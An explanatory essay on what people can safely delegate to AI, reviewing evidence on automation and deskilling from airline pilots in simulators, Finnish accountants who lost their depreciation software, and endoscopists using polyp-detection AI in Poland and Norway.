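# Handing mental work to AI: what people can safely delegate and what weakens their judgement

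## What handing mental work to a machine means, and how its effects are measured

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a notebook or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), the review that later researchers usually cite for the term, even includes tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Most examples are more ordinary. A shopping list saves a shopper from having to remember what to buy, a calculator saves its user from doing long division, and satellite navigation saves a driver from working out the route. A chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose, can save its user from reading a report or deciding what to think of it.

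That last possibility is the worrying one because it concerns judgement, which means reaching a conclusion or decision by weighing evidence, aims and consequences when no fixed rule settles the matter. People can't do all their own thinking from scratch, but they lose abilities they never use, so it matters which parts of the work they can safely hand over. This question has come up for pilots, accountants, doctors, management consultants, programmers, stock analysts, intelligence analysts and students.

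### From shopping lists to chatbots

Older tools did a narrow job and left the rest to the user. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on students' mathematics practice, treats this control over the structure of the problem as the defining feature of offloading in its original sense. Generative AI, which produces text on request, can take over more of the thinking. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) says it now supports tasks such as synthesis, comprehension and reasoning, and can automate others such as planning and decision making. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told Pillay (2026) in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, an article for TIME.

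Unlike a calculator, which gives a number that the user must still do something with, a chatbot can supply a finished conclusion and the argument for it. The user can then pass both on without having thought about either, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Shaw does not object to delegation itself, and told Pillay that the trick is to think first and prompt afterwards.

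The evidence from earlier tools is mixed on whether handing over mental work damages people's own abilities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years, but this is a correlation among people who chose their own habits. A famous finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up has repeatedly failed to replicate. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might not follow the reassuring part of this history, because people now hand over composing the thought as well as storing information and doing sums. They call this a hypothesis, which seems right, because the calculator studies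 did not test generative AI.

### Two ways economists sort tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) examined why industries that adopted computers came to employ more college graduates. They looked at tasks instead of jobs. A routine task, such as calculation or record-keeping, is one that a person or a machine can do by following rules that somebody could write down in advance. A non-routine task is one whose rules nobody understands well enough to turn into code. Their examples include medical diagnosis, legal writing, forming and testing hypotheses, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones.

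In 2003 they could add that very few computer technologies drew inferences, solved novel problems or formed persuasive arguments. AI systems now do all of these things without anyone having written down the rules. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) explain how in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, using the example of faces. People recognise a familiar face easily but could never codify the skill, while a program can learn from labelled photographs which patterns of pixels go with which name. A machine can therefore do a task that is still non-routine, in the sense that no one can state its rules.

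Agrawal and colleagues instead distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how good or bad each outcome would be. Formally, a decision maker chooses the action *x* that maximises the expected value of *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the unknown state of the world and *u* is the payoff. A better prediction gives more precise probabilities for the different values of *θ*. Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to spend time and effort working out *u*, whereas textbook decision theory takes it as given.

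The same prediction can lead a bank to different decisions, depending on how much it loses by turning away an honest customer. Suppose a model estimates a 2 per cent chance that a payment is fraudulent, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank £500. Approval then carries an expected loss of £10. If turning away an honest customer costs £20 in lost goodwill, refusal carries an expected loss of £19.60, so the bank should approve. If it costs only £5, the expected loss from refusal is £4.90, so the bank should refuse.

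The model assumes that only humans can do this second job. That was a reasonable simplification at the time, but a chatbot will now offer a figure for the annoyed customer too, and the bank's manager can accept it without asking whether it is right. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), showed within its theoretical model that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would improve them.

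Both schemes sort tasks, so neither settles which skills a person must keep practising. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, an update of the 2003 work, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as a unit of work that produces output and a skill as a capability the worker has. Doing one task may build a skill that the worker needs for a quite different one. A consultant who has put together fifty sales forecasts by hand has done routine work, but may also have learnt which figures in a client's accounts tend to be wrong. Long division teaches much less, if the calculator studies are a guide. Both tasks are routine, so that label doesn't help anyone decide which to keep. Reserving judgement for humans doesn't help either if people learn what outcomes are worth partly by making the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether a radiologist is still the best person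 to decide what should follow from the scans once a machine reads them.

### One decision in six parts

Deliberation, the process that leads to a judgement, has six parts: framing the question, gathering evidence, analysing it, weighing options, checking the result and deciding what matters. For example, the owner of a chain of nine shoe shops might ask a consultant whether to close the one on a declining high street.

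*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a well-known engineering scheme for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all.

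| Part of deliberation | In the case of the shop | Nearest stage of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Does this shop lose money, or would the chain earn more without it? | None |
| Gathering evidence | Sales, the lease, wages, a talk with the shop's manager | Acquiring information |
| Analysing it | How many customers would move to the website or to another branch? | Analysing information |
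| Weighing options | Close now, close when the lease ends, or ask for a lower rent | Selecting a decision |
| Checking the result | Does the rent in the forecast match the lease? Does the answer survive weaker online sales? | None |
| Deciding what matters | How much are twelve jobs worth to the owner, or a presence in the town where the firm began? | None |

The fourth stage, carrying out the decision, comes after deliberation, as when somebody gives notice to the landlord. Framing, aims and checking have no stage of their own. An engineer automating a cockpit or a chemical plant usually knows in advance what the system is for, so the scheme leaves out framing and aims. The owner of the shoe shops has no such specification. Checking has no separate stage because the human supervisor checks every stage. What economists call prediction falls mostly under analysis, and what they call judgement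 is a large part of deciding what matters.

A chatbot makes these kinds of mental work harder to tell apart, because a single question can hand over all of them. If someone asks it whether to close a shop, the reply may well treat closure as a question about the shop's own profit, a framing that no one chose. A consultant who asks only for the rent figures from a forty-page lease has handed over one kind of work and knows which.

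### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for worrying about the work that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process industries, where operators in a control room keep a plant running.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

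Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. Operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor replacement. They also need time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no such time.

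The machine tends to fail when something unusual is going on, which is when the operator needs more skill than average but has less. Monitoring the machine is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. And it is odd to ask the operator to check the machine's decisions if the company installed it because it decides better than the operator.

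The first people to supervise an automated system are former manual operators, who rely on skills from their old job. Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The most reliable systems may also need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. She recommended short periods of manual control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator.

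Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument that draws on studies of operators without measuring any one group before and after automation. Applying it to AI also needs some care, because a consultant with a chatbot has hours to think, where a plant operator may have seconds. But the consultant gets less warning when the system fails. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and plants have alarms. AI has a jagged frontier, an uneven boundary between the tasks it does well and those it does badly, which does not follow what people find hard. No alarm sounds when a task falls on the wrong side of it, and a wrong paragraph reads much like a right one. Margondai and colleagues report that the language models Xiong and colleagues tested in 2024 mostly stated a confidence of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right, though newer models may do better.

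### Four harms, and the tests that find them

In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, the educational psychologist Salomon distinguished effects *with* a computer from effects *of* it. Effects with a computer are improvements in what a person does while using it, and effects of a computer are any lasting changes in the person afterwards. The terms aided and unaided performance make the same distinction between how well someone does with the tool and how well the same person does without it. A manager normally sees only aided performance, which is the right measure of whether the work is good but doesn't by itself show any of the harms described below.

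One effect is accepting wrong answers through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a consultant copies the chatbot's rent figure although the lease on the desk gives another. A related problem is the error of omission, in which the chatbot fails to mention that the lease has a break clause and the consultant never looks. Average scores hide both errors, because people who accept everything will do well if the tool is usually right. To find these errors, researchers have to include cases in which the tool is wrong and give the same cases to people who have no tool.

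Researchers need a different test for the loss of a skill, because people can lose the ability to do a job and still produce excellent work for as long as the tool runs. The test is to take the tool away. If the work then gets markedly worse or stops, the person is dependent on the tool, but the test alone doesn't show why. They may have had the skill and lost it through lack of practice, which is deskilling. Or they may never have learnt it because the tool did the work from the start. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, call this second case never-skilling, and add mis-skilling, where the learner acquires a faulty skill that passes for a real one. Researchers can show deskilling only if they have a score from before the tool arrived. To detect a failure to acquire a skill, they can compare the person with people who learnt without the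 tool.

People may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measures this by letting people skip problems. In the second experiment, online volunteers solved three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more with or without an AI assistant in a sidebar, then three with no help. They could press a "skip" button at any time, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to attempt the problem. The comparison group also had a sidebar, containing answers they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability. However, someone who cannot do fractions also has a good reason to skip them, though the opening problems at least show whether the groups started at the same level.

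Those opening problems corrected a flaw in the first experiment, which had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. The AI group had help on those problems, so even participants who couldn't solve them alone could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The comparison group shrank from 163 people to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. The people left in the comparison group may therefore have been abler, which would exaggerate any harm from the AI.

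A test given straight after the tool is removed still cannot show that a loss lasts. The World Economic Forum (2021), in an article on digital technology and the mind, argued that the effects researchers had demonstrated were temporary, and that technology had reduced the need for certain mental functions but not the ability to perform them. Gilbert, Risko's co-author, makes a point similar to Pillay's, that maps weakened the incentive to memorise routes but people can still memorise them. To find out whether a loss lasts, researchers need to test people again after a delay and record whether they practised or went back to the tool in between.

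### How the scores can part company

Suppose two groups of analysts answer sets of 100 equally difficult questions. For six months, one group works with an AI tool and the other works without it. In month seven, neither group has the tool. All the numbers are invented.

| Correct answers out of 100, unless the row gives another measure | Tool group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, no tool | 60 | 60 |
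| Month six, tool group using the tool | 80 | 64 |
| Correct on the 20 of those questions where the tool is wrong | 7 | 11 |
| Month six, new questions, no tool | 52 | 64 |
| Questions left blank in that test | 14 | 4 |
| End of month seven, no tool | 58 | 64 |

Aided performance has risen by 20 points and unaided performance has fallen by 8. An employer who looked only at the finished work would see the gain and miss the loss. The third row shows that people using the tool do worse than their unaided colleagues when the tool errs. This points to automation bias, though weaker skills could explain part of the gap.

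When the tool is removed, the group that used it scores 12 points below the comparison group. It has lost eight points since the start, and the comparison group has gained four. If both groups left four questions blank at the start, the tool group got 60 of its 96 attempted questions right, or 62.5 per cent. After removal it got 52 of 86 right, or about 60 per cent. Most of the fall could come from questions that people no longer attempted, unless they skipped the hardest ones, in which case the accuracy figure overstates their ability. After a month without the tool, the group scores two points below where it began. Most of the apparent deskilling has gone, but the group still lacks the four-point improvement that the comparison group made.

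## Airline pilots and accountants under older automation

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who supervise a machine lose the skills they need to take over when it fails, but she did not measure the loss. Airline pilots are good subjects for measuring it because they train to a known standard, spend most of their careers supervising automated systems, and can fly a simulator with those systems switched off.

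### Sixteen pilots with the computers switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots, all volunteers, had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer holds the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and sets a course to each point in turn. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out instructions but gave no advice.

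The pilots flew part of the route on autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them which way to steer, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying from the basic instruments alone. Even so, on the arrival they went off course in one of 48 cases and strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five. On autopilot the figures were zero and one, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away. During this manoeuvre, in one of the two hand-flown conditions, they were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

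Next the researchers took away the flight management computer and its map, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learnt to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so nearly all still knew how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight, and all but one made at least one error in doing so. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point where a pilot who cannot land must give up the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

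Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The altimeter lagged, the heading indicator showed a false direction, and in the last test every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

| Failure | Pilots (of 16) who remarked on a problem | Who compared other instruments | Who left their altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Who found the cause |
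|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they were less good at dealing with it. A second, correct altimeter was in plain view, and all five pilots who did not check it left their assigned altitude. The airspeed failure was the most dangerous. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because such training covers a few familiar failures.

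Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Casner and colleagues infer that the pilots had lost skill in beacon navigation from the fact that all 16 remembered thorough training in it. Only 13 remembered such training in handling puzzling instrument readings, so some of the errors there may have occurred because pilots never acquired the skill. The sample was also small, although Hansman, an outside expert, told Inside Science that its size was reasonable given the cost of realistic simulators.

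### Why hand-flying might last longer

Casner and colleagues had reason to expect this split. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. People who have practised a movement enough no longer need to recall how to make it. Keeping track of a flight, however, is "flat-out intellectual work", as Casner told Inside Science. The pilot has to do it afresh each time, remembering which steps are complete, picturing where the aircraft is and working out what comes next.

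Pilots in an automated cockpit are still supposed to follow the computer's progress on a chart and check its figures with a rough calculation of their own. To find out whether they did, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer running, and 5 per cent of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors.

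The researchers suggest that some pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, and that their skill had faded as a result. That is plausible, but the researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day. Tiredness or boredom that day would have produced the same correlation, even without years of inattention.

Hand-flying skills also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate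 on all five, though they believed they were still highly skilled. Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, so they could have missed smaller losses of precision.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined what pilots forget when they stop flying altogether. It compared 24 Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 pilots. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. On a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more from time away than predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the automated systems work also faded more than knowledge of the basic principles of flight control. These findings are tentative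 because they rest largely on what eight pilots per group said while flying.

Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. Current pilots did no better than those who had been away. Lubold and colleagues suspect that people who always do a task the same way stop using the knowledge behind it.

### Getting pilots to practise

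Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and diagnosis, in flight or on a simulator. They also suggested teaching pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but they were unsure that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

Aviation authorities have worried mainly about hand-flying. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. The FAA advises airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press. The European regulator is more cautious, and in its bulletin of June 2025 it asks pilots to assess the risk before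 flying by hand.

The same article describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines. Thirty per cent admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. The least experienced pilots practise hand-flying least. Pilots avoid practising because the airline's monitoring software may flag an untidy approach, and many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers aboard.

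If Casner and colleagues are right, more hand-flying will not be enough to maintain pilots' mental skills. A pilot who steers by hand along a route that the computer is still tracking gets no practice in working out where the aircraft is. Lubold and colleagues recommend regular review and practice of the mental skills. They also recommend training in self-assessment, because pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done in the simulator.

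### Accountants who lost their software

Office workers rarely have to work without their automated tools, so a loss of skill can go unnoticed for years. An exception is a Finnish accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees, where managers withdrew a program that the accountants relied on. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed the accountants afterwards for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The firm had used the program for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to a later paper that corrects the 2018 paper's figure of over a decade.

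The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from that in its tax return. Someone has to keep track of the difference, because it is very hard to trace once it has built up over several years. The accountants entered the price of each asset and the method of depreciation. The program calculated both sets of figures, filled in a copy of the tax form and supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. It followed rules that its makers wrote and updated when the law changed, and contained no AI in the present sense.

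In 2015 the managers replaced it with a general accounting system that left the accountants to do most of this work in Excel. The accountants found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report some depreciation. They had been unable to list what the new system should do, because they did not know everything the old one had done. The new package left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to allocate depreciation differences. Nobody made the allocations by hand, and the mistake was discovered only when the balance sheets no longer matched. Clients began to ask how they could trust the firm's figures.

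The accountants then taught themselves the job again. They read the regulations and worked backwards from the old program's reports to see how it had calculated its figures. They solved cases together and wrote manuals for one another. The firm sent them on courses and paid the maker of the discontinued program for advice on the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly recovering.

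This story includes two kinds of harm. One accountant had managed fixed assets before the program was introduced and had forgotten how, which is deskilling. Another had not done the work before then and had never learnt it properly. She told the researchers that it would be good to know the basics, but that people don't look into them once a program does the work.

The evidence is thin, though. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and the later paper includes four who had experienced the loss at first hand. Both papers rely on these people's memories, because nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the program's use. The unmatched balance sheets are firmer evidence, but a badly planned change of software could have caused some of that trouble even among accountants who had forgotten nothing.

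### The vicious circle

The later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), tries to explain why nobody saw the problem coming. It starts with two ways people can lighten a tedious and difficult task. They can do it attentively until practice makes it easy, which takes a long time, or they can hand it to a machine, which brings relief at once.

Once the accountants relied on the program and it kept getting things right, they stopped following what it did, stopped keeping up with tax law and stopped checking the reports for which they were legally responsible. One recalled copying the program's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office. As they paid less attention, they understood less of the work, so doing it by hand would have been harder than when they started. That gave them more reason to rely on the program.

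A second cycle operated across the firm. The program saved time and caused no visible errors, so managers saw little reason to insist on training. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching colleagues what the courses covered, but at least one colleague often stopped paying attention during the internal sessions. That accountant left soon after the program was withdrawn, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

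The program had a help function that explained the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it, since reading the explanations took time and they had no immediate reason to do so. Staff may therefore lose understanding even if their firm buys a tool with built-in explanations.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based the circle on the same interviews it is meant to explain. Other professional accountants found it convincing when the researchers showed it to them, but no one has yet tested it by measuring reliance, attention and skill in the same people over several years. The researchers say they cannot tell when the skills were lost.

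### Analysing information or choosing what to do

The evidence from pilots and accountants can't show whether it matters which part of the work a machine takes over. A 2014 meta-analysis addresses this by combining 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had described, or if it took on a later stage. In a hospital, for example, software that recommends a treatment is more automated than software that only suggests a diagnosis.

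The meta-analysis used a rank correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation. While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51, so more automation generally meant better results. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, so more automation generally left them worse at taking over. People also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased, though the experiments disagreed on this.

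The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared a machine that analysed information with one that also selected a decision. The correlation was +0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after it broke down, though the second figure comes from only the two experiments that tested people after a breakdown. This fits the idea that people who still have to choose what to do keep a better grasp of the situation.

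Most of the 18 experiments used students, who used the machine only briefly before it failed. They could have lost track of what was happening, but they had no long-practised skill that could weaken. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex real work.

Even so, the result suggests that the consultant advising the chain of shoe shops would be sensible to ask a chatbot how many customers would move to another branch, and then decide whether to close the shop without asking it. If the consultant lets the chatbot make that decision and it turns out to be wrong, they may be slower to see what has changed.

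### A routine task worth knowing how to do

Calculating depreciation is largely routine. Unusual cases require some interpretation of tax law, but the program did most of the work by following rules its makers had written. A manager who automated all routine work and left the rest to people would have automated this, and for seven years nothing seemed to go wrong.

The accountants had understood the job through doing it. After the change, they still had Excel for the arithmetic, but they did not know that depreciation differences had to be allocated at all, so they could not notice when that step was missing. The pilots' errors were similar in one respect. They could tune a radio beacon, but several did not check the chart for what to do once they reached it.

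The firm may still have been right to automate the work. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the program highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. Profit margins were thin and the manual work took a lot of time. Rinta-Kahila does not think that organisations should avoid AI. An old skill can safely disappear if nobody will need it again, but people at this firm needed it to specify a replacement for the program and to answer for the tax reports, which they had signed off without checking. It would probably have been enough for several accountants to work through some cases by hand each year, since leaving the knowledge with one person was too risky.

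Specialists in automation now extend the warning to AI, and told Athow (2025) that it is hollowing out expertise. The older systems are an imperfect guide to AI's effects because they did much narrower jobs. A chatbot can take over questions that those systems left to people, such as where the passengers should go or whether a client should buy a building. Its mistakes are also harder to predict. The accountants could send off unchecked reports for years because the program was nearly always right. People who do the same with a chatbot's work may be caught out much sooner, and if so, its errors might keep them more alert than the accountants were.

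## Doctors who search for polyps with AI

Nobody had tested the Finnish accountants before their software arrived, so the researchers had to rely on people's memories. Clinics that examine the bowel, however, routinely log what doctors find in each examination, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after an AI system arrives.

### The examination and its score

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist looks mainly for polyps, which are small growths on the lining. One kind, the adenoma, can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes it.

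The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate can fall either because doctors overlook more adenomas or because fewer patients have any.

The AI system takes over only part of the search for polyps. It analyses the camera's picture during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the camera into every fold, because the system can't flag tissue that never appears on the screen. The doctor also decides whether each marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it.

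### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they did 648 examinations with the AI switched off and found an adenoma in 145 of them, or 22.4 per cent.

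That is an absolute fall of 6.0 percentage points and a relative fall of 21 per cent. At the old rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance between sets of patients, is √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648), or about 2.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points to one of 10.5. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur in slightly less than one in a hundred such comparisons. But the calculation treats every examination as independent, and only 19 doctors carried them out.

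The doctors in the study were still using AI on some days, although Fortune (2025) described them as having had their AI tools taken away. Their clinics belonged to a trial called ACCEPT. Once the system was in place, the date of the examination determined at random whether the AI switched on. The comparison of 28.4 with 22.4 per cent is observational because the trial did not randomise which doctors or clinics received the system, or which patients came before and after it arrived.

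The random part of the design allows a comparison between days with and without AI. On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3 per cent. This was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It was also 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI. That gap could be due to chance too. If it is real, less careful searching on days without AI can't explain it, so either the doctors also searched less carefully with AI or something else had changed at the clinics.

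### What else changed that winter

The patients' median age fell from 62 before the AI was introduced to 59 afterwards, and adenomas are much more common in older people. But the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, and men have more adenomas than women. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced. However, they adjusted for age only by splitting patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and the records gave no reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases.

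The clinics also did more examinations of the kind in the study, with the number rising from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the free appointments to people on their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which would have shown it. The total workload may not have risen, since these figures leave out the screening examinations that stopped.

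Season is another possibility, because the first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. Figures from the same months a year earlier, or from clinics without AI, would have helped to rule this out.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7 per cent, fell by 12 percentage points, while the rates at the two that started near 22 per cent fell by about one point and four points. An unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and for the 14 men only from 25.2 to 22.4. A few doctors could therefore account for much of the overall fall, although the rate fell at all four clinics.

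### Attention or skill

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They measured none of these, and the paper they cite for the idea is about education. They also cite two experiments with doctors. In one, doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping them look for polyps. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support.

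If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably changed how they searched rather than lost the ability to find polyps. The airline pilots who struggled to navigate by beacon had not practised for years. These doctors are unlikely to have lacked practice, because they did 648 examinations without AI in about three months, four-fifths as many as before, after decades of working only without it. But someone used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less hard when no box will appear, and this drop in effort might wear off quickly. Researchers could test whether the doctors kept their skill by showing them recorded examinations with known polyps and asking them to search as carefully as they can.

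For the patient, of course, a missed adenoma is equally bad either way.

A commentary published with the study, quoted by Scimex, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were more cautious. In a letter to the journal, they argued that doctors may shift their attention to other work when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning the picture and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That is possible, but the study did not measure it, and it would not help a patient whose doctor had stopped scanning on a day without AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

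### Norway and Japan

The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that didn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

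| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing access to it. Three of the experienced doctors improved between the first phase and the last, and three declined. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the less experienced group ran from 21 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 34 per cent higher. For the experienced doctors it ran from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, which seems to rule out a lasting fall as large as the one seen in Poland.

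Both studies can be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention could have worn off. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that inattentive doctors miss. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing.

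The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so practice could have hidden any harm caused by the AI. Nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without AI, because there was no comparison group that learnt without it over the same period. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

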